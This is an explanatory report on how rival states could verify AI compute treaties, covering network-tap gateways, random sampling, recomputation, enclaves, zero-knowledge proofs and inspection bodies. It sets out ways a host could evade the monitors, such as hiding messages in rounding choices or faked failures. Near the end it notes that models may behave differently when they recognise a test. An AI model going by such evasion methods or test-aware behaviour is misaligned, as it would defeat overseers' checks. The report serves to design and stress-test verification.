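Cankaya explains in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* that operators can add network taps, which copy the traffic on a cable, to existing data centres, either on the cables to the outside world or on those between the machines. The outside cables are easier to start with because they carry mostly text during inference, while chips that train a model together exchange far more data than a tap could cheaply record.

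Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, designed a gateway for the outside cables. It would work in four steps:

1. All traffic entering or leaving the data centre passes through the gateway, which computes a hash for each group of data packets.
2. The gateway sends the hashes to the inspector over a separate optical fibre.
3. A splitter, which divides the light in a fibre without needing any electronics, gives the host a copy of that signal. The host computes the same hashes from its own record and checks that nothing else has gone out.
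4. The host stores the original traffic in case the inspector asks to check part of it.

Only hashes leave the building, though their number would probably give the inspector a rough idea of how busy the data centre was.

The host could try to smuggle data past the gateway in parts of a packet that nobody normally reads, or in the timing of the packets. The gateway would overwrite those parts with random numbers that both sides helped generate, and release packets on a fixed schedule. Neither side would have to trust a chip supplied by the other. The need for such trust held back information barriers for warheads.

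Cankaya and colleagues have not built the device. Their software simulation handled about 39 megabits a second, while a typical cable at the edge of a data centre carries 100 gigabits. They expect a demonstration to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. That seems plausible, because stock exchanges and military networks already use similar components.

The gateway would not stop an engineer from carrying out a portable drive, so guards would also have to control the doors. Nor would it stop the host from computing in secret inside the building, and some results are small enough to slip through the gateway. For example, the host could fake hardware failures and encode a message in the points at which answers broke off. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a cluster of 200,000 chips could send out about one kilobit a day this way, or roughly 20 words. That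 is too little to smuggle out weights but enough to report whether a secret experiment had worked.

### Checking a random sample

*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a MIRI draft by Cankaya, describes a next step in which the inspector names some of the hashes and the host brings the matching data into the sealed room. Computers there check that the data produce the same hashes, repeat the work the host says it did, and compare the results. If the host cannot produce the data, it fails the check.

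Suppose that a fraction *p* of the recorded segments are false and the inspector checks *n* of them at random. The chance of finding at least one false segment is:

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If 1% are false, 300 checks give 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. Smaller cheats need more checks:

| Segments checked | Chance of detection if 1% are false | Chance of detection if 0.1% are false |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 10% |
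| 300 | 95% | 26% |
| 1,000 | more than 99.9% | 63% |
| 3,000 | nearly 100% | 95% |

As with racks, the number of checks needed hardly depends on the size of the data centre. In a cluster of 200,000 H100s, 1% of the work is what 2,000 chips can do, or about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP in 90 days. Inspectors would need about 3,000 checks to have the same chance of catching a run a tenth of that size.

This calculation assumes that the host handed over its hashes before learning which segments the inspector would choose, and that every false segment fails its check. The second assumption is much harder to meet.

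### Repeating the work

Inference is easier to repeat than training, because each answer depends only on the weights, the question and some settings. A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and usually picks each one partly at random. *DiFR* (2025) introduces a method in which a trusted copy of the model repeats these choices with the same random numbers. In tests, 300 tokens were enough to detect almost perfectly whether a provider had secretly switched to a cheaper version of the model with its weights rounded to four bits. A second version of the method, which compares short fingerprints of the model's internal calculations, needed only two tokens.

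Training is harder to check because each step starts from the weights that the previous step produced. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes two proposals. In proof-of-learning, by Jia and colleagues, the developer regularly saves the weights and records which data it used, so that someone else can rerun any stretch of training between two saves. Shavit adapted the idea to regulation. Software on the chips would save and hash the weights, and inspectors would use a cluster that both sides trusted to compare these hashes with the developer's transcript of the run.

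The host has to decide how often to save the weights, because saving them more often reduces the computing needed for a check but takes more storage. If the host saved them every hour during the 90-day run on 10,000 H100s, the run would be divided into 2,160 stretches, and repeating 300 of them would take 14% as much computing as the whole run. If the host saved them every minute, repeating 300 stretches would take only about 0.2%. But the 405 billion weights of Meta's Llama 3.1 take up about 810 gigabytes, so saving them every minute for 90 days would fill about 105 petabytes.

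*Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang) suggests keeping only the last 100 steps, which would take 81 terabytes for a model of that size. Inspectors would then have to choose their samples during the run, unless the host could regenerate older steps exactly from occasional full copies.

*OVIG* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tested a system for customers who pay another company to adapt an existing model. A committee repeats randomly chosen stretches of the training and compares the gradients, which are the corrections that training makes to the weights. None of the attacks tested succeeded, even when the attacker knew the rules and tried to stay just within them. The system still worked with stretches of 2,000 steps, which cut storage by a factor of almost 2,000. It added 14.3% to the computing. But the committee sees the training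 data, so a state would want the committee to work in the sealed room.

### Rounding errors leave room to cheat

Repeating a calculation on AI chips does not always give exactly the same answer. The chips round their results, so the order in which they add numbers matters. For example, a machine that keeps only three digits rounds 100 + 0.4 to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. Parallel processors may finish in a different order each time, so two runs of the same calculation can differ slightly even when nobody has cheated.

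Inspectors therefore have to accept small differences, and a dishonest host can exploit this tolerance. Suppose a model is almost equally likely to write "big" or "large", and rounding could tip the choice either way. The host can then pick the word and encode a hidden message in a series of such choices. Cankaya and colleagues, drawing on earlier tests, estimate that a host could hide about 0.1 bits per token this way.

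If each token carried 0.1 bits of hidden data, 200,000 chips that each produce 2,000 tokens a second could leak 40 megabits a second. At that speed, the host could smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days. This is a worst case, in which the cluster runs at full capacity and the host controls every answer.

A narrower tolerance causes more false alarms. In tests by Su and colleagues, fewer than 0.5% of honest stretches of training failed when the training set-up stayed the same. If the rate were 0.5%, an honest host facing 300 checks would still have a 78% chance of at least one failure. When they varied the data and hardware, the average failure rate was 0.055%, which would give a 15% chance. Two rivals would need to agree beforehand on what happens after a failed check, because neither could tell at once whether cheating or a rounding error had caused it.

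A better solution is to make the calculation exactly repeatable. Cankaya and colleagues say this is already possible for inference if the host records details such as the software version and which requests a chip handled together. They add that the Chinese firm DeepSeek has published software that gives identical results for a request whatever other requests the chip handles with it, apparently with little loss of speed.

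The evidence for training is less encouraging. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues report that exact repeatability slowed the training of a model with seven billion weights on eight H100s by 1.6 to 8.2%. Developers of larger models often split each layer's calculations among several chips, and the available settings for exact repeatability then cut the speed at which those chips exchange data by 64 to 89%. A purpose-built program might avoid most of this loss, but nobody has shown that yet at full scale.

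### Certificates that a run produces as it goes

A developer could also produce the evidence during training. For *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) wrote software that adds an entry to a signed chain after each training step. The entry contains hashes of the data and short fingerprints of the weights before and after the step. The software makes each fingerprint by combining the weights in a fixed set of random ways, which takes little time. A cheating developer would have to change a great many weights to keep the fingerprint the same. The software also repeats occasional steps, chosen at random, to check them, and this catches large changes more easily than small ones.

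The verifier receives the signed chain and can use it to check whether a particular text was in the training data. Liu and Sharma tested the method on models with between 100 million and two billion weights. For the largest model, the method made training take at most 19% longer and use at most 11% more memory. Llama 3.1 is 200 times larger than the largest model they tested.

Liu and Sharma designed the system to make academic results easier to trust, and it would need changes before rival states could use it. In both of the settings they consider, the verifier has the finished model. A state would not hand over its model, so the part of the check that uses it would also have to take place in the sealed room. Their practical version also depends on a scrambled program that runs on the developer's own computers, and they assume that the developer cannot copy, alter or imitate it. That assumption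 may be reasonable for a university laboratory, but an intelligence service could assign a large team to breaking the program. Liu and Sharma suggest a stronger cryptographic version, which would be slower.

### Accounting for the rest of the chips' time

A perfect record of one run does not show that the host did no other training. The host could let inspectors check every detail of a modest run while training a larger model on other chips, so inspectors also have to compare the declared work with what the host's chips could have done.

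Suppose the host declares that 10,000 H100s did 2.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP of work in total over 90 days, running at 33% of their peak speed. If they actually reached 40%, the declaration would omit about 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. An honest developer could plausibly reach either speed, so the inspectors could not rule out a secret run of that size unless they could predict how efficiently the declared work should run.

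Power measurements could help. Ansari reports that software using data such as power and network traffic has recognised AI training with 95% accuracy across ten types of model. But nobody has systematically tested such software against an operator trying to fool it.

*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) is an early, small-scale study that uses measurements of the current one Nvidia H200 draws. It cites a dataset in which training episodes are hidden inside declared customer service. A real host could also run pointless calculations to make an idle chip look busy, so current readings would be more useful alongside repeated samples of the work.

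Inspectors might also fill the machines' memory with random numbers and then ask for some of them back. If the memory was full of these numbers, the host could not have kept a secret model there. An early test by Amodo, a hardware engineering firm, reportedly took about a day to wipe one rack and left more than 100 terabytes unwiped, enough space for a hundred one-terabyte models.

### Secure enclaves

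Some AI chips, including the H100, can already sign reports about the software they are running. Such a chip starts only with approved control software, keeps its work in a protected area called a secure enclave, and signs the report with its built-in secret key. The host could send the report to an inspector, who would learn which program had run and perhaps a result, such as a test score, without seeing the data.

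Cloud companies sell enclaves in AI chips to customers who want to keep data private. Under a treaty, the enclaves would have to be much more secure, because the host would own the chips and could take them apart in a laboratory. Similar technology in ordinary processors has a poor record. Ansari lists several successful attacks on Intel's enclaves, including Foreshadow, Plundervolt and SGAxe, and notes that attackers can also learn secrets from a chip's power use and timing. Ansari judges that enclaves in AI chips need more research before governments can rely on them.

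Both sides would have to trust the manufacturer, as they would when using these keys to identify chips. The US government might obtain Nvidia's keys and forge a report, and the Chinese government might do the same with Huawei's. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a University of Oxford report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, says that nobody can verify the whole structure of a finished advanced chip without destroying it.

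Harack and colleagues see enclaves as one of the quickest routes to verification, because some leading chips already have them. Cankaya, however, would give up on making any advanced chip that two rivals could both trust. Cankaya is more convincing for a treaty between the United States and China, though enclaves could still serve as a second check on evidence from other sources.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

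Zero-knowledge proofs, which researchers have also proposed for verifying warheads, could replace the sealed room. The host would send a mathematical proof that it had done a calculation correctly, and the inspector would not have to trust any of the host's machines.

The difficulty is the amount of computing the proofs require. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues report that one system needed about an hour to prove a result from a model with 81 million weights. Another, zkLLM, proved a single pass through a model with 13 billion weights in under 15 minutes. The same chip would run the pass itself in well under a second. For training, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cite an estimate by Mauricio Baker and colleagues that proofs would multiply the computing required by about 500,000. At that rate, a 90-day run would take more than 120,000 years on the same machines.

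Random sampling makes proofs of inference look more practical. The version of Cankaya's draft on the forum LessWrong, *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, includes a calculation for 200,000 chips serving a model with 13 billion weights. With another 100 chips, the host could make about 11,000 proofs a day. If every proof passed, the inspector could be 95% confident that less than 0.028% of the requests had broken the rules. If all requests were the same size, 0.028% of them would be the work of about 56 chips. A model a hundred times larger would need about ten times as many chips making proofs for the same assurance, assuming that costs keep rising as slowly as they did in zkLLM's tests.

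Existing proof systems use exact whole-number arithmetic, while AI chips round their results, so the proof is about a slightly different calculation from the one the chips did. Most systems also reveal the general design of the model, such as its number of layers, which a laboratory might consider secret.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues think they can avoid both problems. In their design, the developer publishes hashes of its data, starting weights and training method, and network taps independently hash the traffic between servers. The inspector then picks random moments in the run. The developer repeats the calculations from those moments, and the proof checks samples of the results against the earlier hashes. They estimate that this would add 2 to 10% to the cost of a run like Llama 3.1's and that a working version would take about 36 months.

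Those figures are estimates for a system that does not exist yet, and 13 problems remain open. The design does not yet cover reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns by attempting tasks, or runs spread over several data centres. It also does not cover models that use only part of their weights for each token, such as DeepSeek's V3.

### Designs that combine the methods

*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, which Baker and colleagues wrote for the research organisation RAND, proposes six layers of verification. The layers would be largely independent of each other, so a cheat would have to get past all of them.

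| Layer | Evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Protected logs of what the chips ran | Each side may distrust the supplier |
| Network taps | Traffic between chips, compared with the declared work | The strongest versions need new hardware next to the chips |
| Power meters and other sensors | Readings that should match samples of the declared work | Methods are unfinished and need trusted clusters |
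| Whistleblowers | Confidential reports from staff | Depends on how many people know, and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Contradictions between staff accounts | Accomplices may lie successfully |
| National intelligence | Spying and intercepted communications | Other countries cannot easily check it |

The first three layers are technical checks on machines, and the other three rely on people. Baker and colleagues think that states could set up the human layers with little preparation, but that a determined state could get around the technical ones until much more research is done. Because informants in China and Russia risk prison, a treaty that relied on the human layers in its early years would monitor those countries less effectively than others.

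Harack and colleagues focus on the hardware. They assume that militaries will use AI for secret work, that developers can spread a training run over many small sites, and that algorithms will improve quickly. They propose producing the hashes with either enclaves in the chips or narrow-purpose devices on the network. The network devices could be much simpler than an AI chip, and the two sides could make them together in older factories. Harack and colleagues think engineers might design and install them in as little as several months with a focused effort.

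In both cases, the host would then send encrypted data to a neutral data centre that the two sides had built and guarded together. The computers there would run the agreed tests, and neither side would see the other's data. This would be hard for a secretive state to accept, because the weights of its best model would leave its premises, and a flaw in the encryption or the guarding could give them to a rival. China would also need to approve the transfer under its secrecy and data laws.

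Cankaya's design keeps the data at the host's site, in a sealed room that might hold only three racks of computers. The host, the inspector and a third party would each supply one set of computers, from different suppliers and with different software. All three sets would receive the same data and run the same checks, and a result could leave the room only if all three produced it. The host would see every result that went out. Cankaya thinks the whole system would be acceptable only if it cost less than 10% as much as the AI hardware, and preferably less than 1%.

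A rival's computers would still be reading the host's secrets inside the room. If the inspector's machine deliberately gave a wrong answer, the other two machines would block the result, but the failure could leak one bit of information to the inspector. Leaking a whole model this way would take trillions of failures, but a single bit could answer a yes-or-no question, such as whether the training data included a certain weapons report. The two sides would therefore have to agree on how many failures to allow before investigating.

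One reader of the LessWrong version objected that a cheat could hide among false alarms. If the system regularly flagged honest work, inspectors would get used to dismissing its alarms. Cankaya accepts that treating every fault as cheating would wreck the agreement, but the draft does not set out a procedure for telling the two apart. This may be harder to solve than the engineering problems, because each government would have to judge the other's explanations for faults.

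### The first pilots

Much of this work is moving from written proposals to tests on hardware. On 28 July 2026, leading figures from the major AI developers asked the US government to support work on tools that could help control the pace of automated AI development. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes a pilot that combines network taps with the *DiFR* method on one rack of Nvidia H200s. The taps would record the traffic, and the system would rerun parts of the declared work to check whether the results matched that traffic.

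Amodo's account gives no results from the pilot. One rack should be enough to find out whether taps lose data at full speed and how often honest work fails the check, but not whether the method would work for training across thousands of chips, where traffic is much heavier.

Amodo says that another company, Lucid Computing, is running a harsher test on racks of H100 servers. A government-funded team tries to defeat the verification methods, controls the test plan and publishes its results, including the failures. Tests like this will probably be more useful to treaty negotiators than demonstrations with a cooperative host, because a real host might use its intelligence service to try to get around the equipment.

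### Which promises could inspectors check?

Inspectors are closest to being able to check a promise that a group of chips will do only inference. They would record a hash of the approved model, put taps around a few hundred chips at a time and recompute a random sample of the answers. A chip that was secretly training would produce too few answers for the power it used. The host could fake the missing answers, but the fakes should fail when inspectors recomputed them.

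A promise about one site does not restrict how the model's outputs are used elsewhere. Because reinforcement learning consists largely of inference, the host could run the approved model on monitored chips to generate attempts at tasks, send them out as if to a customer, and update the weights on hidden chips. Inspectors could detect this only if they also asked who the customers were.

Checking that a host trained a particular model with the code and data it declared looks possible within several years. The first usable system would probably cover the early stage of training, when a model learns from existing text, since reinforcement learning is harder to repeat. A check for forbidden material would need more than hashes, because rewriting a passage about a pathogen changes its hash completely. Software in the sealed room would have to read the training data and identify its subject matter.

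A cap on compute is harder to verify because it applies to all the compute used to train the model. A host could start from a model it already had and declare only the extra training. To prevent this, the record would have to begin with random weights or with a model whose record the inspectors had checked. Models from before the treaty would have no such record, so negotiators would have to agree on a compute figure for them. Inspectors also could not verify a cap low enough for undeclared or excluded military chips to exceed.

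None of these methods could show that a state had done no dangerous research. Small experiments need few chips, and researchers can develop a new training method partly on paper. Even if inspectors could read every request to a model, they would have to judge each request's purpose, and a question about a virus may come from a vaccine laboratory or a weapons programme. Cankaya suggests that AI programs could screen samples inside the sealed room, but hosts could learn to disguise their requests, and the programs would sometimes flag innocent users.

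*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) assesses 20 ways of governing the use of finished models. Fifteen rest on technology already in commercial use, but Ansari rated none adequate when a capable state runs the model itself. Harack and colleagues are more hopeful about computing in data centres. They judge that inspectors could not verify rules on it today but could after five years of serious effort. They expect verification of rules on AI-enabled weapons, which may operate far from any data centre, to remain limited even then.

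## Who would carry out the checks and build the equipment?

Most ways of checking a training run need equipment inside the host's data centre. The host will worry that equipment built by the inspector's government could be used to spy, and the inspector will worry that equipment built by the host could give false results. Warhead inspectors had the same problem with information barriers, but it is worse for AI because the chips are far more complex and companies in the two rival countries design most of them.

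### China's complaint about the H20

On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia over suspected "backdoors", or hidden means of access, in the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market to fit American export limits. The American government had only just agreed to let sales resume. The regulator noted that American lawmakers wanted exported chips to report their location, and said American experts had described Nvidia's tracking and remote shutdown technology as mature. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors.

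The regulator published no evidence, and it may have wanted to push Chinese companies to buy Chinese chips. But Nvidia had no way to prove that the H20 was clean. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* cites researchers who sabotaged a circuit by changing only the impurities that make silicon conduct. The change added no parts and did not alter the layout, so even an electron microscope would be very unlikely to reveal it.

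Two weeks after the summons, Reuters reported that American authorities had secretly put location trackers in some shipments of AI chips that they thought smugglers might divert to China, according to Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025). Putting a tracker in a crate is ordinary police work and quite different from building a backdoor into a chip, but a Chinese security official who remembers UNSCOM's camera relays in Iraq may not care much about the difference.

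Americans have the same fear. In 2018 Congress barred federal agencies from buying Huawei's telecoms equipment, and it would be very unlikely to allow a Huawei monitor into a data centre that served the Pentagon.

### Location checks in exported chips

Members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act, the proposal that worried Beijing, in May 2025. It would require exporters to show that advanced chips had not gone to forbidden countries. They could do this through visits to the buyer's site, statements from companies, or "pings" that the chip has to answer, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

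A ping uses timing to show how far away a chip could be. A server at a known place sends the chip a random number, which the chip signs with its secret key and sends back. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a server in Singapore gets an answer in 4 milliseconds, the chip is at most 400 kilometres away. A chip in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away, would need at least 26 milliseconds. A smuggler can delay the answer but can speed it up only by copying the key and answering from a computer in Singapore.

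The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Bill Foster, a congressman who supports the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that the company could meet them. Supporters point to the scale of smuggling. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025.

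In July 2026 the Senate was preparing to add the bill and two others on chip exports to its version of the annual defence bill, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (Senator Banks's office, 2026). Beijing denounced the plan as a threat to global supply chains, according to *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026). *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (Political Wire, 2026) reports that Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed the measures on 3 December. His approval was the last the bills needed to join the package, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026), but Congress still had to pass the package. The text that the House Rules Committee (2026) published in June would give the Commerce Department a year after enactment to impose the requirement.

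Faisal reports that Nvidia, without waiting for the law, will require specialist AI cloud companies outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track chips for American government audits.

A treaty could use pings too, but they would be less useful there than in export control. An answer within half a millisecond shows that a chip is within 50 kilometres of the server, but not which building it is in, and a secret cluster could be across town from the declared one. The American law might also make a treaty harder to reach. If Chinese officials first encounter chip monitoring as a way to deny them chips, they will probably suspect the same purpose in any monitor that an American inspector brings.

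### Equipment that both sides can check

One answer is to make the parts that both sides must trust simple enough for either to take apart. An optical splitter, for example, can be two glass fibres fused together, which a technician can examine under a microscope. In the design described in *A system overview*, both sides would need to trust only parts like this, one-way optical links and the walls around the equipment. If examining a part properly means destroying it, either side could pick an installed one without warning, replace it with a spare and take the original to a laboratory.

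Glass cannot compute, so the system still needs processors, which the two sides could design together. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, judge verification one of the more suitable subjects for joint work. They recall that in the early 1960s the United States shared basic designs with the Soviet Union for devices that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. These designs were simple enough to explain without revealing weapon secrets. But they also warn that a partner could put a backdoor into jointly developed equipment. Joint design lets each side see the plans, but it does not prove that the factory followed them.

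There may also be too few Chinese partners. Cankaya's *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* describes a Berkeley workshop of about 40 people, who thought the Chinese research community working on AI treaty verification was "essentially nonexistent". The joint paper by Chinese and American scholars in November 2026 suggests this may be changing, but the work also needs chip engineers.

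In the third approach, the inspector and the host each bring their own device, so they do not need to design one together. Both devices do the same job, and glass splitters let each side see what the other's device sends out. Each side has to trust only its own device.

### Fingerprinting traffic without a trusted chip

The gateway that Cankaya and colleagues proposed in June 2026 for a data centre's outside cables, which sends the inspector only hashes of the traffic, depends on this kind of mutual checking:

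| Part of the gateway | Who might distrust it | How they can check it |
|---|---|---|
| The inspector's hashing device | The host | Compute the same hashes from the host's own record |
| The host's device that re-sends the hashes | The inspector | Compare what went in with what came out |
| The device that cleans the packets | Both | Compare its output with the agreed random numbers |
| The glass splitters | Both | Take them apart |

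The inspector's device could hide a message in the timing or colour of its light, so the host's device re-sends the hashes. It converts the light into an electrical signal and back, which removes anything hidden in the light itself, and transmits at its own pace, which removes anything hidden in the timing.

Both sides have to contribute to the random numbers that the gateway writes into each packet. The numbers have to be random because outsiders who could predict them might hijack customers' connections. If one side chose them alone, it could use them to send coded messages. So each side's generator commits to a number before it sees the other's, and the gateway combines the two. For example, if the host's number is 0110 and the inspector's is 1010, the gateway writes a 1 where the digits differ and a 0 where they match, which gives 1100. The result is random as long as at least one side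 chose at random.

An inspector can sometimes work out short messages from their hashes. A chatbot often sends its answer one token at a time, each in its own packet. A typical model has about 200,000 tokens to choose from, so an inspector who knew the rest of the packet could hash all 200,000 possibilities and look for a match. With *n* tokens in a packet, there are 200,000ⁿ possibilities. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that a chip as fast as those used for Bitcoin mining could try 5.2 × 10²⁰ possibilities in a month, enough to cover every three-token sequence and about a third of four-token sequences. If the inspector tried only the 1,000 most likely tokens at each step, the chip could cover sequences of almost seven tokens. An easy fix is to put at least ten tokens in each packet or make one hash from a hundred packets.

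Larger groups also need less storage, but the host then has to repeat more work whenever the inspector picks a hash. In the worst case, with no grouping or compression, a data centre with 100,000 chips would have to keep about 1,260 petabytes of traffic a year. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that the disks would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1% of the cost of the data centre.

The gateway would leave some gaps. The host controls traffic to many customers, so it could send a secret message through the order in which their packets leave. The gateway could stop most of this by fixing the order and number of packets for each connection. It would not stop secret messages coming in, so a hidden job could receive instructions from outside even if it had trouble sending its results back. Radio signals, power lines and heat could also carry data around the gateway. Operators of the most secure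 data centres would also want to keep their internal traffic encrypted. The gateway can hash encrypted traffic if the host keeps the keys for later checks, but a host that chose its own keys could hide a message in them.

The design gives the inspector a record to test, but only for work whose traffic passes through the gateway. It also does not determine whether a job was allowed. Cankaya and colleagues want specialists to attack a working version once someone has built one.

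### Paying someone to break it

Lucid Computing, a start-up, is setting up such attacks on other equipment. Its *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes a project inside a government-funded research institute that runs its own computing clusters. Lucid will fit monitoring equipment to two servers, each with eight H100 chips, while they do their normal work. The equipment has to support claims about where the chips are, what kind of work they are doing, and which model they have loaded.

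Lucid does not see the institute's plan of attack beforehand. The attackers will try to replace the low-level software that starts the servers, fake the chips' signed reports and power readings, send data out by hidden routes, and tamper with the hardware. The two organisations agree on the rules for publication before testing starts.

Lucid wants to estimate computing from power use to within 10%, and to detect any chip moved without permission. An error of 10% would be good for one instrument but not enough by itself, because on 10,000 H100s over 90 days it could hide a run of about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, three times the limit in MIRI's draft treaty.

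The 18-month project has no results yet. Lucid says that it is not building "a treaty-grade verification stack", and that nobody has worked out how to go from 16 chips to 100,000. The first version also relies on secure enclaves, so a Chinese inspector would still have to trust Nvidia's keys. The project's most useful product may be the list of attacks that worked, because people working on other designs could learn from it.

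Public tests have a limit that Lucid can't remove, because an intelligence service can buy the same equipment, practise on it in secret and save its best attack for actual use. *A system overview* offers some reassurance by noting that a state that wants to stay in a treaty has to avoid detection every time it cheats. If a trick had a 95% chance of going unnoticed each day, its chance of lasting through a 90-day training run would be 0.95⁹⁰, or about 1%. This calculation assumes that each day's chance of detection is independent. If a flaw in the equipment let the trick work every time, the cheating would never be detected, which is a good reason to use devices from several makers that are unlikely to share the flaw.

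### Inspectors from the rival, an institution or a neutral country

People still have to install the equipment, count chips and question staff. Andersson Sundén and colleagues used a database at Uppsala University to look at who carried out the checks under 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties. In treaties between two states, the parties inspected each other under 95% of the mechanisms, and inspectors from an institution did the work under 4.9%. In treaties with more members, inspectors from an institution did it under 47.4%.

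These figures show what states agreed to and don't measure which inspectors were better at catching cheats. The number of states in each agreement explains part of the pattern. The Chemical Weapons Convention has 193 members, which makes 18,528 pairs of states, too many for anyone to organise mutual inspections. The United States and China are only one pair, so past agreements suggest that they would inspect each other.

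If rival states inspect each other, the inspectors have a strong incentive to look hard, and the host knows from the start whom they work for. But their findings would persuade few other governments, since each side could dismiss the other's report as propaganda. Mutual inspection also stops when relations break down, as it did under New START.

An international body is harder to dismiss, and would suit a treaty with many members. AI treaties would need a lot of remote monitoring, such as cameras and seals that report continuously, and Andersson Sundén and colleagues found that institutions used it at eight to nine times the rate of states inspecting each other. They propose a new organisation for AI, modelled on the OPCW, in which an unusual reading could trigger an inspection automatically. No government would have to make an accusation, which could get round the reluctance that has left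 the chemical weapons treaty's challenge inspections unused. Members would have to agree on what counts as unusual, though, and a host that knew the threshold could stay just below it.

A body that collects many states' secrets is also a good target for spies. In April 2018 Dutch intelligence caught four Russian military intelligence officers beside the OPCW's headquarters in The Hague, with equipment for breaking into its wireless network.

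A neutral country could supply the inspectors, guard the sealed room or store spare devices. The Uppsala analysis has no separate category for this, but the Korean armistice of 1953 included a similar arrangement. Teams from Sweden, Switzerland, Poland and Czechoslovakia were to watch ports in both halves of Korea for new weapons. The American-led command complained that the Polish and Czechoslovak members were obstructing inspections in the North, and in 1956 it ended the teams' work in the South. Each side had chosen two of the four supposedly neutral countries, and the members favoured the side that had chosen them.

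Suppliers from neutral countries can also prove untrustworthy. Crypto AG, a Swiss company, sold encryption machines to more than a hundred governments while the CIA and West German intelligence secretly owned it. China and the Soviet Union were suspicious and did not buy the machines. Neutral suppliers are particularly hard to find in the chip industry. Faisal reports that one of the American bills now attached to the defence package would give allies 150 days to match US controls on chip-making equipment. The bill is aimed mainly at Dutch and Japanese companies.

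Since 1991, Brazil and Argentina have run a joint agency that sends Brazilian inspectors to Argentine nuclear plants and Argentine inspectors to Brazilian ones. The inspectors have a rival's motive to look carefully, but they work for a shared organisation with one set of rules and records. The two countries had begun to reconcile by then, which the United States and China have not. Even so, a small joint agency looks like the best fit for a two-party treaty. Technicians from a third country could perhaps supply the extra set of computers that Cankaya wants in the sealed room.

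### Pay and loyalty

Good inspectors would be expensive. Andersson Sundén and colleagues report that inspectors at the IAEA and OPCW earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. They add that the OPCW loses expertise because it limits staff to seven years.

Paying 200 inspectors $500,000 each would cost $100 million a year, about 3% of the price of 100,000 H100s in 2025. That is affordable, but an international organisation would struggle to justify paying them several times what its nuclear inspectors earn. It could reserve the high salaries for the few people who design checks and judge disputed results. Good technicians could count racks and check seals, and many of them work outside the AI industry.

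Low pay also creates a loyalty problem. An inspector who hopes to join an AI company next year has a reason to go easy on it, and one who has just left a company knows things that its competitors would pay for. The organisation could require inspectors to wait before taking such jobs, but would have to pay them while they wait.

Governments will put pressure on their citizens too. China's 2017 intelligence law obliges Chinese citizens to support the state's intelligence work, and American agencies would no doubt approach American inspectors. An AI inspectorate should at least pay its own staff, which UNSCOM mostly did not do. *A system overview* suggests that hosts should insist on inspection teams with varied backgrounds, whose members watch one another. The surest protection is to show inspectors as little as possible, such as only a pass or a fail, so that they have little to reveal.

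### Where the records would stay

The same reasoning favours keeping the traffic records with the host, as *A system overview* proposes. A rival that obtained even an encrypted copy could store it for years until someone found a flaw in the encryption. The neutral data centre that Harack and colleagues propose would make it harder for a host to destroy evidence but would put many secrets in one place.

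If the treaty collapsed, an inspector who held only hashes would have almost nothing to exploit. If the data were stored in a neutral data centre, the two sides would have to agree on who would destroy it and who would witness its destruction, at a time when they agreed on very little.

If the host keeps the records, it could delete them, but a missing record would count as a failed check. Inspectors could also retest old records with better software and find cheating they had missed. To allow this, the host would have to keep its customers' private requests for as long as the treaty demanded, which would attract hackers and might break privacy laws. Keeping the records for a fixed period, perhaps a year or two, would be a reasonable compromise. Inspectors could keep their hashes much longer, since hashes take up less space and reveal little.

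### Dong Ting's case for joint checks

Some Chinese scholars also want outside checks. Dong (2026), in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, argues that governments are wrong to try to rebuild trust before they cooperate. Dong, an associate professor at Tsinghua University in Beijing, points out that Cold War arms control began without trust and relied on seismic monitoring, satellites and inspections. Dong says AI checks should be "continuous, independent and jointly designed", because a single certificate soon goes out of date and models may behave differently when they recognise a test.

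The case for joint design is that Beijing cannot separate the present tests from the interests of American companies. American institutions write most of the standards, American companies build the products, and Washington uses the same language of risk to justify export controls. Dong accepts that Washington is distrustful too, since safety pledges that no outsider can check do little to reassure it. Scientists from China, the United States, Europe, Singapore and elsewhere should agree on which abilities to test, what evidence to require, and how to check it without exposing weights or trade secrets.

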